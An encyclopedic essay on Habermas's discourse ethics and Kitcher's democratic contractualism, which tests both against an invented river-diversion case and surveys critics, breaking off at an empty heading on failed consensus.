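# Agreement in an inclusive conversation of all affected parties as the standard of moral correctness

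## What does it mean to make a conversation the test of right and wrong?

Some moral philosophers hold that a moral norm is correct if everyone it affects would accept it in a conversation held under good conditions. A norm is a general rule of conduct, such as a ban on slavery or a duty to keep promises. Jürgen Habermas and Philip Kitcher have developed the idea most fully. Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, developed his version, discourse ethics, from the early 1980s on. Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, named his version democratic contractualism in 2021.

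They set somewhat different conditions, but each requires a conversation that includes everyone affected, and whose participants know the relevant facts and take one another's interests seriously. An *ideal conversation* would fully meet such conditions, which no real one does. Its *verdict* is whatever all the participants accept, or would accept, at the end. An *affected party* is anyone whose interests would benefit or suffer if people generally followed the norm. The conditions can conflict. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, points to a tension in Kitcher's version between including everyone and requiring virtuous participants; people whom a norm has badly hurt, for instance, may have little sympathy for those who gained from it.

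Kitcher and Habermas came to the idea by different routes. Kitcher (2022), in *A method for moral progress*, starts from the abolition of chattel slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He asks how these changes came about, in the hope of making later ones "less chancy and less bloody", and he counts exclusion among the main problems that moral progress has to overcome. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, starts from modern societies, whose members no longer share a religion or a way of life that could settle moral disputes, yet go on arguing as though reasons could settle them. They still share the practice of argument, and Habermas looks for the moral standard there.

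### The river case

In an invented case, a valley considers a rule that would let upstream users divert the river in dry months. Four hundred farmers would each gain a little. A hundred fishers would each lose a lot, and so would 20 seasonal workers, who have no vote in the valley. Future generations will inherit the river in whatever state the rule leaves it. The residents vote, and the rule passes.

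If every farmer and fisher votes by interest, the rule passes by 400 to 100. It would still pass, by 400 to 120, if the seasonal workers could vote, so their exclusion is only part of the difference between this vote and the conversation that Habermas and Kitcher have in mind. A vote also ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Adding up the gains and losses could correct for that. If each farmer gains one unit of well-being and each of the 120 others loses more than three and a third, the total loss exceeds the total gain, even without counting people not yet born.

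The conversation test also differs from this sum. Suppose the total slightly favoured diversion. A fisher could still ask why her livelihood should suffer for a small improvement in 400 other people's, and the rule would meet the standard only if she too could accept the answer. She could also propose an alternative, such as compensation or diversion only in the driest weeks.

It is hard to get everyone to agree when they know exactly what they stand to lose. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) thought that requiring unanimity under full information would decide only a few obvious cases. He made a related objection to R. B. Perry, who in 1926 had tied right action to the reflective agreement of people with full knowledge and a benevolent concern for one another. Rawls argued that nobody could draw any conclusions from this formula without a far more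 elaborate account. Perry's formula is close to Kitcher's, so the objection applies to both.

Habermas and Kitcher can reply that people's wishes may change during the conversation. Habermas requires participants to overcome their egocentric perspective, and Kitcher requires them to adjust their wishes in response to those of others, which he calls mutual engagement. This answers Rawls only if people adjust their wishes enough. In the valley, the conversation will produce a verdict only if it changes what some of the 520 living people want or leads them to an arrangement that none of them had thought of.

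### Correctness, justification and legitimacy

Suppose the valley did hold a long and open conversation about the river. Its members might hope to learn whether the diversion rule is morally correct, or at least to gain good grounds for believing that it is. Or they might want to know whether the valley's council has the right to enforce it. Philosophers distinguish these as correctness, justification and legitimacy, and a rule can have one without the others.

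A farmer who has read the best hydrological survey and heard out every fisher may believe with good reason that the fish will return each autumn. If they never return, she was justified in thinking the rule harmless, but the rule was still wrong. Habermas makes the same point about factual truth, that a statement may not be true however well someone has justified it, and he treats moral rightness as analogous to truth in this respect. Krassimir Stojanov, a philosopher of education, explains the analogy through inclusion. On his account, the rightness of a norm goes beyond any local agreement because the perspectives and interests of everyone potentially concerned have to be included, and that process never ends. On that reading, agreement among the valley's 520 people would justify them in adopting the rule for now, but a family from the estuary whom nobody had thought to invite could still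 show that it was wrong.

Legitimacy concerns political institutions and the decisions people make within them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense of the word from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, the valley's government is legitimate if people there believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if its power or authority is actually justified. For Rawls, institutions can be legitimate but unjust, though they cannot be just but illegitimate. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that either can exist without the other, because he ties justice to the kind of social order a state imposes and legitimacy to how the state imposes it. On either view, a properly run vote could give the council the right to enforce a rule that is morally wrong.

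Habermas has separate principles for legitimacy and moral correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his principle of democracy holds that a statute is legitimate only if it can win the assent of all citizens in a legally constituted process of lawmaking. His moral principles, known as (D) and (U), refer instead to everyone a norm affects. If the seasonal workers are not citizens, the principle of democracy does not require their assent, but the moral principles include them on the same terms as the farmers. The two kinds of principle are not completely separate, since Habermas also says that legitimate laws must not contradict basic moral principles. A defender of the diversion rule therefore could not show that it was legitimate in Habermas's sense by appealing to the vote alone. The result of the vote also has no direct bearing on whether the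 rule is morally correct.

### Realism, Kant and hypothetical agreement

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts which hold whatever anyone thinks or agrees to. A realist may value a conversation as a check on her judgment, but she denies that agreement could make the diversion rule right. Habermas and Kitcher both reject realism. Habermas argues that factual statements describe how things are, whereas moral statements tell us what to do, and that we can no longer appeal to a divinely created or natural order for moral statements to describe. Kitcher rejects what he calls the Discovery View, on which moral progress consists in finding truths independent of any mind. Julia Hermann reports in Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* that he regards morality as a "social technology" which our ancestors invented because people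 respond too little to one another's needs.

Other philosophers also tie morality to what people could will or accept, but do not require anyone to talk. Immanuel Kant asked whether a person could will the principle of her action as a universal law, a question she can answer alone. Habermas objects that Kant assumed each of us can imagine everyone else's situation, which is safe to assume only where people live in much the same way. Rawls has several parties choose principles of justice, but behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knows his own class, talents or idea of a good life. Because nothing distinguishes the parties, the same arguments convince them all, and Rawls says we can view their agreement from the standpoint of one person picked at random. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), uses no veil. He holds that an act is wrong if any principles that permitted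 it could reasonably be rejected by someone, and a careful person can try to work that out alone by comparing the objections open to people in different positions. Habermas and Kitcher make actual exchange central, between participants who know who they are and what they stand to lose, and who can be surprised by what the others tell them.

### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

Rawls also supplied the terms "perfect", "imperfect" and "pure" procedural justice to describe how a procedure may be related to the right result.

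Rawls illustrates perfect procedural justice with the division of a cake, assuming that equal slices are fair. If the person who cuts must take the last slice, he will cut equally to get as much as he can. We know which result is fair before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to produce it.

A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure. Again there is an independent criterion of the right outcome, since the court ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of legal rules can guarantee that result, and a court may convict an innocent man even if everyone involved acts properly.

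Gambling illustrates the pure kind. When people freely place a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. An observer has no independent criterion for judging that the wrong person won.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) extends the scheme from justice to moral change. It interprets Kitcher as a pure proceduralist about progress, someone who holds that a change counts as progress solely because of the procedure that produced it. A realist, by contrast, will compare any real conversation to the trial. She might compare the ideal conversation to the cutting of the cake, if she believes that fully informed and sympathetic people would be sure to find the truth. She and the pure proceduralist would then agree that a norm is correct exactly when the ideal conversation would endorse it, but disagree about why.

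### Two questions and four positions

This disagreement is about whether the verdict is *constitutive* or *evidential*. If it is constitutive, the verdict is part of what makes the norm correct, just as the bets are part of what makes the gamblers' final holdings fair. If it is evidential, the verdict helps us find out whether the norm is correct, but the norm's correctness does not depend on it. A separate question is whether correctness requires *actual participation*, in which the affected people speak, answer and accept or refuse in person, or whether another person can instead reason about what they would say. Philosophers often conflate the two questions, but either answer to one is compatible with either answer to the other.

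| | Actual participation required | Actual participation replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict constitutive** | Habermas, on the plainest reading: the answers of those concerned help to make the norm valid | Rawls on principles of justice: the agreement makes them just, but one person can work it out |
| **Verdict evidential** | A realist who thinks that only the affected people can supply the evidence | A utilitarian who uses an imagined conversation as a check |

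Habermas writes that agreement depends on the "nonsubstitutable" yes or no of each individual. He adds that people's acceptance of a factual statement only indicates that it is true, whereas their acceptance of a moral norm makes a "constructive contribution" to its validity. If he is right, even a wise and well-informed judge would be premature in declaring the diversion rule correct before the fishers and seasonal workers had answered, because their agreement is part of what would make it correct. The unborn cannot answer, but Habermas lets participants argue on behalf of people who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his critics see this concession as a return to the solitary reasoning he wanted to leave behind.

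Rawls shows how a verdict can be constitutive even when nobody is consulted. He says that his imagined choice behind the veil, the "original position", uses pure procedural justice as the basis of the theory, so that whatever principles the parties agree to will be just. He also says that it is not a general assembly, and that any of us can "simulate the deliberations" at any time by reasoning under the same restrictions. In his gambling example, by contrast, he insists that the procedure must actually be carried out. The difference lies in how many results each procedure allows. Fair bets could leave almost any distribution of cash, so only the bets people actually placed can determine which distribution is just. Rawls designs the veil so that whoever reasons behind it will always choose the same principles, so an actual meeting would add nothing. The valley's conversation is not guaranteed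 to reach a single result. If it could end in compensation or in a shorter season of diversion, depending on who spoke and what occurred to them, a solitary thinker could not tell which was the verdict.

Kitcher's view is harder to classify. He thinks it silly to assemble a group whenever one of us has a moral problem. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes his advice that individual deliberation "follow the contours" of the conversation the group would have. This allows individual deliberation to sometimes replace an actual conversation, even if the conversation's verdict is what makes an act right or wrong. But the advice is for individuals, and it does not settle what a society owes to people whom its rules will hurt.

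A valley resident who holds an evidential position may be convinced that diversion is wrong if it does more harm than good, whatever anybody agrees to. She may still insist that the fishers attend as witnesses, because nobody else knows what a dry July does to a household that lives on its catch. David Estlund's theory of democracy has a related structure, though its subject is legitimacy. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* summarises it as the view that democratic decisions are legitimate if they come from a process that tends to be the best feasible tracker of the truth. The truth is independent of the process, but the decision gets its authority from the process.

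Her neighbour may share her view of what makes the rule wrong and see no need for the meeting. Utilitarians, as Rawls describes them, judge any arrangement by an independent standard, the greatest net balance of satisfaction. A utilitarian neighbour might imagine the conversation to find harms he had overlooked, or he might consult household accounts and catch records. If he could learn as much from those as from the fishers, he would not need to ask the fishers anything to judge whether the rule is correct.

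## How does Habermas's discourse ethics test a norm?

Habermas's theory starts with ordinary remarks. Suppose a farmer tells a fisher to keep her nets out of the upper pools of the river until he has finished watering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, Habermas thinks that a speaker who wants to reach an understanding makes three *validity claims* at once. The farmer claims that what he says or presupposes is true, that he is right to say it, and that he is sincere. The fisher can challenge the first claim by replying that her nets do not affect his watering, the second by replying that farmers have no right to give fishers orders, and the third by replying that he only wants the pools for himself. By speaking, he has implicitly guaranteed that he could give her reasons if she asked.

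Andreas Dorschel objects that a hearer can also reject a remark for its volume or style, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Habermas assumes there are exactly three validity claims without a real argument for that number. But the test of norms needs only the claim to rightness, so it could still work if there were more than three.

People settle most such challenges quickly. The farmer explains himself, or reminds the fisher of an arrangement she had forgotten. If they still disagree, they can set aside the dispute over the nets and examine the claim itself. Habermas calls this *discourse*, and he calls it *practical discourse* when the disputed claim is that a norm is right. The fisher now asks whether anyone should follow a rule that gives farmers first use of the pools. The farmer cannot answer that the rule is already in force, because they are arguing about its authority.

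Practical discourse differs from bargaining. Habermas distinguishes an agreement, which people reach because the same reasons convince them, from a contract, which each party signs for his own advantage. Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics alongside him, defends the distinction in an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990). Apel argues that someone who signs purely out of self-interest has a reason to break the contract whenever he can get away with it. Threats and offers also influence the terms. And the parties can profit at the expense of someone outside the contract, as criminals do when they agree not to interfere with one another's drug trade. The valley's farmers and fishers could likewise share the river between them and let the estuary run dry.

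### What people assume when they argue

To argue with someone is to try to convince her by reasons. Habermas holds that people cannot seriously attempt this without assuming that their exchange meets certain conditions. He names four as the most important:

- The conversation is open to everyone who could make a relevant contribution.
- All participants have an equal chance to contribute.
- They mean what they say.
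- Nobody is under external or internal coercion, so only the better reasons move people to say yes or no.

In 1983 Habermas used a more detailed list of rules for discourse by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express her attitudes, desires and needs. Habermas never offered a complete list.

Habermas is describing what people have to assume if they are to take the result of an argument seriously, even though a fisher who owes a farmer money may in fact keep quiet about the farmer's plans for the river. Suppose the council announced, "By locking the fishers out of the hall, we convinced ourselves that the diversion rule is fair." The announcement undermines itself, because a council that had to silence its opponents has little reason to trust the arguments that won. Philosophers call it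 a *performative self-contradiction* when what someone asserts conflicts with what she must assume in asserting it. The standard example is G. E. Moore's "It is raining but I don't believe it," which could be true but which nobody can sincerely assert.

### The principles (D) and (U)

Habermas developed discourse ethics in a series of essays. He died in March 2026 (Dege and Braun, 2026, *Celebrated philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies aged 96*), leaving several versions of its two principles but no single definitive statement of the theory.

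According to principle (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone affected could approve it as a participant in a practical discourse. The principle sets this condition but gives no guidance on how people could come to agree or which of their reasons should count. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas extended the principle from moral norms to norms of action in general, including legal ones.

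Principle (U), the principle of universalization, is a rule for arguing specifically about moral norms. Under (U), a norm is valid only if all affected can freely accept its foreseeable effects on everyone's interests. Habermas compares it to the principle of induction, which scientists use to get from particular observations to a general law. People similarly use (U) to get from what a norm would do to each of them to a conclusion about whether it is valid for all. They bring the norms from their lives and disputes, and use (U) to test them, not to generate new ones.

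The wording of (U) changed between 1983 and *The Inclusion of the Other* (1996, in English 1998), the book from which *Communicative Ethics* comes.

| | 1983 | *The Inclusion of the Other* |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Every valid norm must meet the condition | A norm is valid when it meets the condition |
| **What people assess** | The likely effects of general observance on everyone's interests | The likely effects on each individual's interests and value-orientations |
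| **How they accept it** | All affected can accept the effects | All concerned could accept them jointly and without coercion |
| **Alternatives** | The effects must be preferable to those of known alternatives | No mention |

The two wordings differ little over coercion, because a second formulation from the same 1983 essay, quoted by Gaon (1998) in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, already requires that people accept the effects freely. The addition of "value-orientations" is more substantial. A fisher may care about fishing as her family's way of life as well as for the income, and the later wording explicitly includes such concerns. Habermas explains that "jointly" requires participants to take up one another's perspectives and be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others. It would therefore not be enough for all 520 people to accept a norm for separate, private reasons.

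### Testing the river rule

Suppose the river carries ten units of water in an ordinary dry month and seven in the driest, and the fish need six. The diversion rule lets the farmers take five units in any dry month. That leaves five in an ordinary month and two in the driest, so the fish die.

To apply (U), the residents ask whether everyone could accept the rule's effects: a little more water for each farmer, no livelihood for the fishers and seasonal workers, and no fish for later generations. A farmer who defends the rule needs a reason that a fisher could also accept. He can tell her that the extra water would improve his harvest, but she can reply that he would have a harvest without it. He can't persuade her by citing the total gain unless she already believes that other people's gains can make up for her ruin, so the rule seems to fail.

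Suppose an amendment guarantees a minimum flow of six units. The farmers may take whatever exceeds that, four units in an ordinary dry month and one in the driest. Every farmer still gets more water than he did before the proposal to divert it. The fish survive, though the catch may shrink, and the fishers and seasonal workers keep their livelihoods. A farmer could complain that he might have had more, but he would have to explain to the fishers why his extra unit matters more than their living. The amended rule therefore plausibly passes, provided the fish need only six units. If they turn out to need eight, the residents will have to discuss the rule again.

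Another rule, for example a guarantee of seven units, might also pass. It would leave the farmers three units in an ordinary dry month and none in the driest, and perhaps everyone could accept that. But the farmers prefer a guarantee of six units and the fishers prefer seven, so neither can pass if the 1983 clause about alternatives requires everyone to prefer a norm to every known alternative. The clause could instead mean a preference that the participants form together after hearing one another out, but the wording does not settle this. The later version avoids the problem, since two different guarantees can both be acceptable to everyone. It does not tell the residents which to choose, but they could settle that by a fair compromise, which Habermas allows where argument cannot find an interest that everyone shares.

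### The derivation of (U)

A moral sceptic will ask why she should accept (U) at all. In 1983 Habermas wanted to give her a reason that she could not reject, on the ground that she too engages in argument. His derivation has roughly this form:

1. Anyone who seriously argues relies on certain presuppositions, and she contradicts herself performatively if she argues against them.
2. They include openness to everyone with something relevant to contribute, equal chances to speak, sincerity and freedom from coercion.
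3. To justify a norm is to show everyone concerned, by reasons, that it deserves their recognition.
4. Therefore a norm is justified only if all affected could freely accept the effects of its general observance on everyone's interests.

The conclusion is (U). Habermas at first inferred (D) from (U), but he later reversed the order and used (D) to express the third premise.

The first premise comes from Apel, who claimed that it gives ethics an "ultimate justification", in which basic moral norms follow directly from what people presuppose when they communicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas uses performative self-contradiction only to identify the rules of argument and denies that any moral norm follows directly from them. Christoph Lumer reports that Habermas tried Apel's approach in the manuscript of his 1983 book but then gave it up.

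The rules of argument bind people only while they argue. A farmer who must let a fisher speak at a meeting is not thereby obliged to leave her any fish. Habermas relies on this point to answer critics who suspect that his derivation is circular because he has built morality into the presuppositions of argument. He replies that openness in an argument only means that anyone may join in, and does not imply that any norm of action binds everyone.

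But if the presuppositions contain no morality, it is hard to see how they could yield a moral principle. Habermas argues informally that when everyone can join in and has an equal say, and nobody deceives or threatens anyone, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can affect the outcome. This does not follow. In a valley where everyone, fishers included, believes that God granted the river to the founding farming families, people could discuss the matter openly and sincerely and agree for that reason that the farmers may divert as much water as they like, without ever considering what this would do to anyone. They would have met all four conditions and justified the rule to one another by reasons, but they would not have applied (U).

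Habermas could object that people in modern societies no longer share such beliefs, so only reasons about their interests and values could still convince everyone. That may be true, but it is a historical claim that does not follow from the rules of argument alone.

### What critics and defenders do about the gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none of Habermas's critics, and hardly any of his followers, think his logical derivation of (U) works. James Gordon Finlayson regards (U) as an inference to the best explanation and argues that it needs extra premises from Habermas's theory of modernization. Those premises would rule out the valley of the founding families, but only by treating it as premodern.

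Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher sympathetic to the project, thinks (U) is redundant. She would keep (D) and defend it with two openly moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Her version is more explicit about where the morality comes from, but a sceptic can reject both premises without contradicting herself.

Uwe Steinhoff attacks an earlier part of the theory. Habermas holds that using language to reach an understanding is more basic than using it to get what one wants, and that the second use depends on the first. Steinhoff argues that all of Habermas's arguments for this fail, and that seeking an understanding is itself a way of pursuing one's ends. If he is right, a farmer could go to the meeting simply to win. He would need to seem sincere and open to persuasion, but he would not have to be either. Joseph Heath defends Habermas, arguing that people who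 only pursued their own ends could not have a language. Even if Heath is right, he has supported only the first premise, and the people in the valley of the founding families do not arrive at (U) even though they are entirely sincere.

William Rehg, in *Insight and Solidarity* (1994), makes the most serious attempt to repair the derivation. He adds the premise that moral norms bind people in general, so accepting one affects how everybody pursues their own interests and idea of a good life. If (D) requires that all affected could agree to such a norm, and each of them may raise any concern in the discussion, they will have to consider what the norm does to each person. This explains why (U) mentions interests, which the original premises left unexplained. Rehg's premise makes the inference stronger, but it relies on a conception of morality that not everybody shares. A believer in the founding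 families' grant could reject it because he thinks that the rule owes its authority to God, whatever it does to anyone's interests.

Habermas gradually claimed less for the derivation of (U). In *The Inclusion of the Other*, he calls (U) a proposal "arrived at abductively", meaning a hypothesis people adopt because it would make good sense of how they justify norms. They may be content with it as long as it proves useful and has no counterintuitive results. It ought, for instance, to select norms that express human rights. He still describes a derivation from the presuppositions of argument together with (D), but says this is only a sketch and needs support from modernization theory.

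That support is open to Amy Allen's objection that Habermas relies on a picture of history as progress, in which European modernity counts as more advanced than other ways of life. If so, (U) may express the outlook of particular societies, a suspicion he had hoped to dispel by deriving (U) from argument as such. The derivation then supports (U) only for people who already think that a norm needs justifying to everyone it affects. Many people think so, but the sceptic can go on arguing without accepting (U).

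### Moral questions and the good life

In the early 1990s Habermas began to distinguish three kinds of practical question. *Pragmatic* questions concern the means to a given end, such as which pump would move the water most cheaply. *Ethical* questions, in his special sense, concern what a good life is for a person or a community. The valley's residents might ask whether they want to remain a fishing valley, and they can answer only by drawing on their own history and values. *Moral* questions concern what is equally in everyone's interest, and (U) applies only to these. Habermas later said he should have renamed the theory "the discourse theory of morality".

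Habermas gives moral norms priority over values. The farmers' agricultural traditions cannot outweigh a valid norm against ruining other people, however much the farmers value them. Charles Taylor and Martin Seel argue instead that the good comes before the morally right. Other critics, including Hilary Putnam and Thomas McCarthy, doubt that norms and values can be sharply separated. For example, to decide whether compensation would make diversion acceptable to a fisher, the residents have to know whether she would lose an income or a way of life, and that depends on what she values.

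Habermas accepts part of this. He speaks of a remnant of the good at the core of the right, and his later wording of (U) lets people bring their values into the discussion. The distinction can still be useful if it concerns what people may conclude from their values. The fisher may explain what fishing means to her, and the others have to take that into account when they consider how the rule would affect her. But she may not demand a rule whose only justification is that fishing is the best way to live, because a farmer who disagrees could not accept it. This gives Habermas most of what he needs, although it separates the two kinds of question less sharply than he wanted.

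### Justifying a norm and applying it

(U) tests a norm by the foreseeable effects of everyone following it, but nobody can foresee every situation in which the norm might matter. Suppose the residents have adopted the minimum flow of six units, and in August, with the river at exactly six, a fire breaks out near the village. The only way to stop it is to pump water from the river. Pumping would break the minimum-flow rule, but the duty to save lives requires it.

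Klaus Günther, a German legal philosopher, separates the justification of norms from their application. People justify a norm by asking whether everyone could accept it as a general practice, then apply it by considering all the relevant features of a situation and asking which valid norm is appropriate. In the fire, the duty to save lives is appropriate, but the minimum-flow rule remains valid. The residents need not test it again under (U) just because they should not follow it in this case.

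Habermas adopted Günther's principle of appropriateness and accepted that (U) alone does not fully extend the moral point of view to particular judgments. (U) is then easier to satisfy, since a norm does not have to produce acceptable results in every imaginable case. But even with a complete list of valid norms, the residents would need another discussion to decide what to do in August, and they could disagree about which features of the situation were relevant.

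### Could any norm pass?

Almost any norm is bad for someone. Abolishing slavery deprives slaveholders of their wealth, and a ban on fraud harms people who profit from it. If everyone affected has a veto, almost no norms would seem to pass (U). Christopher McMahon raises a related difficulty for readings on which validity depends on a joint judgment of all affected. As soon as one person departs from a norm, it loses everyone's agreement and so its validity. Nobody could then tell the person who broke it that he had made a mistake.

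Habermas can reply that (U) concerns what people could accept in a discourse that met the four conditions, so a slaveholder's refusal does not determine whether a norm is valid. He has to consider slavery from the position of the people he enslaves and give them a reason for it that they could accept, and his own profit is not such a reason. Some people may lose under a valid norm, but (U) requires that they could accept their losses in light of what the norm, and its absence, would do to everyone else. If validity depends on what people could accept, the same reply works against McMahon, because breaking a norm does not show that a person could not accept it.

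This deals with people whose only argument is their own advantage. It helps less with disputes, such as those over abortion and assisted dying, in which each side has listened carefully and still weighs the same considerations differently. More argument may not bring them together. In his later work Habermas restricts morality to a small set of thin, universal norms and leaves many other questions to ethical discussion, legislation or compromise. This restriction protects (U) from the objection partly by conceding it, because people are left without a moral verdict on many of the questions that divide them most.

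### An abstract participant?

Stella Gaon argues that Habermas makes incompatible demands of the people who apply the test. He wants them to judge impartially, so he credits them with the ability to distance themselves for a time from the norms of every existing way of life. But he also wants them to be real people, and insists that their identities and differences should have "full play in discourse". In her view, participants who really leave their ways of life behind become abstract reasoners of the kind Habermas criticised in Kant, while participants who stay as they are remain partial, and the procedure does not ensure an impartial result.

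She builds on Benhabib's distinction between the "generalized other", whom we respect as a rational being with the same rights as everyone else, and the "concrete other", a particular person with a history, attachments and needs. Benhabib argued that people cannot really exchange perspectives under moral theories concerned only with the generalized other, because these theories leave out everything that makes one perspective different from another.

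The philosopher Rainer Forst replied to Benhabib that an abstract standpoint may be enough to establish basic principles of equality and reciprocity, and that people can then treat one another as concrete persons when they apply those principles. Gaon thinks this may help Rawls but cannot help Habermas, who wants to find the principles themselves in the way real people argue.

Habermas replies that he idealizes only the conditions of the discussion, not the participants. Without their life histories and needs, they would have nothing to discuss. He can add that each participant need not be impartial. The fisher and the farmer may each argue from their own position, but each has to find reasons that the other can accept, and this can push the result towards impartiality. If the procedure works this way, Gaon's dilemma loses much of its force.

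It keeps some force when a person cannot distance herself from a value without giving it up. Suppose one of the fishers believes the river is sacred. Habermas allows her to express this belief, and the others must take seriously what the river means to her. But in the discussion it counts as her value-orientation, one among 520, whereas she thinks it is a truth about the river that should settle the matter for everybody. She can take part on Habermas's terms only by treating her conviction as something the others may reasonably decline to share. A farmer who thinks of the river as a water supply does not have to make a comparable concession.

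## What does Kitcher mean by a conversation under mutual engagement?

Kitcher starts from the problem that morality first solved, whereas Habermas starts from the practice of argument. Kitcher's book *The Ethical Project* (2011) tells a history of morality and uses it to develop a method for dealing with moral questions. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher 2012) gives a shorter version, which begins with apes.

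Kitcher argues that chimpanzees and bonobos can live together because they are capable of *psychological altruism*. One animal adjusts its wishes, emotions and intentions to those it perceives in another, without hoping for a later reward. But apes respond to only some companions, and tempting food can make them ignore even a friend. Kitcher speaks of an *altruism failure* when someone could clearly perceive another's wishes but does not adjust to them. Among apes such failures lead to conflict and then to long bouts of reassurance. Smith, in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, quotes Kitcher's remark that chimpanzees in a very tense group may huddle together for up to six hours a day.

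Kitcher suggests that once our ancestors had language, they found a less laborious remedy: the members of small bands talked over what had gone wrong and agreed on rules, probably starting with rules to share food and not to start fights. He admits that parts of this history only show how things could have happened. His method relies on its claims that morality began as a joint remedy for altruism failures and that every adult in the band had a say.

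Kitcher argues that there are no moral experts, because people made morality together and nobody can claim to have discovered its truths ahead of everyone else. Zed Adams, one of the book's commentators, asked why not, since Kitcher calls morality a technology and other technologies have experts. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, concedes that when everyone agrees on what a rule is for, a person who knows how to achieve it is an expert, as a hydrologist would be if the people in the valley only wanted to know how much water the fish need. But morality has acquired further functions over time, such as making richer and more varied lives possible, and these can conflict with the original one. Everyone has to decide together how much weight each function should have, and a philosopher can only make proposals.

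Kitcher makes large proposals himself, including an equal chance of a worthwhile life for every human being. A fictional student in *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue* (Mantzavinos, 2012) finds this inconsistent, because Kitcher leaves it to the conversation to decide what is good and then announces what is good himself. The objection fails if Kitcher is speaking as one participant among others. But then his proposals have no special authority, and the student wonders why anyone should listen to them.

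### Why everyone still counts

Kitcher thinks the early bands listened to every adult because they needed everyone's help against their rivals. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, objects that this equality of bargaining power disappeared long ago. A ruling group can now keep the peace by threatening people whose wishes it ignores. In the valley, the farmers could probably frighten the 20 seasonal workers into silence. If morality began as a way to avoid the harms of conflict, it is unclear why the farmers should do more than that. Smith similarly argues that people can ignore vast amounts of animal pain without cooperating with one another any less.

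Kitcher replies that conflict is only a symptom of people responding too little to one another, which he compares to an infection that a doctor has to treat at its source. This explains why he would not count a frightened silence as a solution, but it gives a farmer who only wanted the conflict to end no reason to agree.

Francesco Testini (2024), in his review *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress*, argues that a conversation built on sympathy and mutual respect already presupposes an equal right to take part, which is itself a moral judgment. Kitcher can accept that he starts with moral commitments, because he does not claim to justify morality from nothing. He offers a conception of the good, a method and a diagnosis of present problems as a package, and asks whether they fit together. People who followed the method should endorse the conception of the good, which should in turn support the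 method. Anyone who wants to leave the seasonal workers out needs a rival package with a rule for deciding whose wishes count, and Kitcher thinks it is very hard to find one. Like Benhabib, he therefore has an answer for people who already accept some moral equality, but less to offer a consistent sceptic.

### The stages of mutual engagement

Kitcher's ideal conversation includes all human beings, including those not yet born. Nobody could hold such a conversation, and he expects that any attempt would produce a cacophony. But smaller groups of people with different backgrounds can deliberate well to the extent that they meet the standards of the ideal. He calls those standards *mutual engagement*, and they concern both what participants believe and how they respond to one another.

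The cognitive conditions require that participants not be mistaken about the natural world, about what an action would do to others, or about what others want. They must also see how people's preferences would change if everyone knew what everyone else wanted. In the valley, the farmers have to give up their belief that the fish will return each autumn, if the evidence is against it. Some assume that the fishers would be happy to take money and leave, and they have to find out whether that is true. They should also realise that a fisher who now opposes any diversion might accept some once she understood what a dry summer does to a small farm.

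The participants then filter their desires, setting aside any that conflict with moral rules on which they already agree. Suppose one farmer supports the diversion partly because it would ruin a fisher who once testified against him. Everybody in the valley agrees that revenge is no reason to ruin someone, so the participants discard that desire before they weigh the rest. Filtering works badly when the agreed rules are bad. In a society that agrees that love between men is shameful, it would remove the wishes of the people who most need a hearing.

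In *primitive mirroring*, each participant sees what the others want and gives it some priority among his own wishes. The farmers originally wanted five units of water in every dry month, and the fishers wanted the river left alone. After mirroring, the farmers might ask only for water above a guaranteed flow of six units, while the fishers might accept diversion of any flow above seven. The adjustment has to be partial, because if each side fully adopted the other's wishes, they would swap positions and still disagree.

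They are now one unit apart. In *extended mirroring*, participants deal with a remaining conflict by considering how other people react to the wishes on each side, how people assess those reactions, and so on indefinitely. A seasonal worker might notice that several farmers think their neighbours could manage without the extra unit. She might also notice that the fishers discount this opinion because the farmers who hold it have their own wells. To reach an overall judgment, she needs a way of combining all these assessments, which Kitcher calls a *scheme of balancing*.

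People may use different schemes. If the worker gives every person's reaction the same weight, the 400 farmers will probably prevail and the guarantee will be six units. If she gives more weight to people who could lose their living in a bad year, she will probably favour seven. If participants still disagree, their last task is to state their schemes openly and discuss how well each responds to everyone's predicament. A simple head count does badly in that discussion because, like the valley's original vote, it ignores how much each person stands to lose. But many other schemes take account of that, and Kitcher, who calls his proposal a "first crude effort", has no rule for choosing among them.

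Kitcher also allows a weaker agreement, in which everyone finds an answer acceptable even if some don't think it is the best one. He warns against dismissing even full consensus as impossible, since people have so rarely come close to meeting the conditions of mutual engagement. Loving families and close-knit communities come closest, he says, and they often solve hard problems. That is some evidence that mutual engagement works where it exists. It is weaker evidence about a valley whose members make their living in conflicting ways, and weaker still about humanity as a whole, because families usually begin with the affection that strangers would have to develop.

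### When consensus fails

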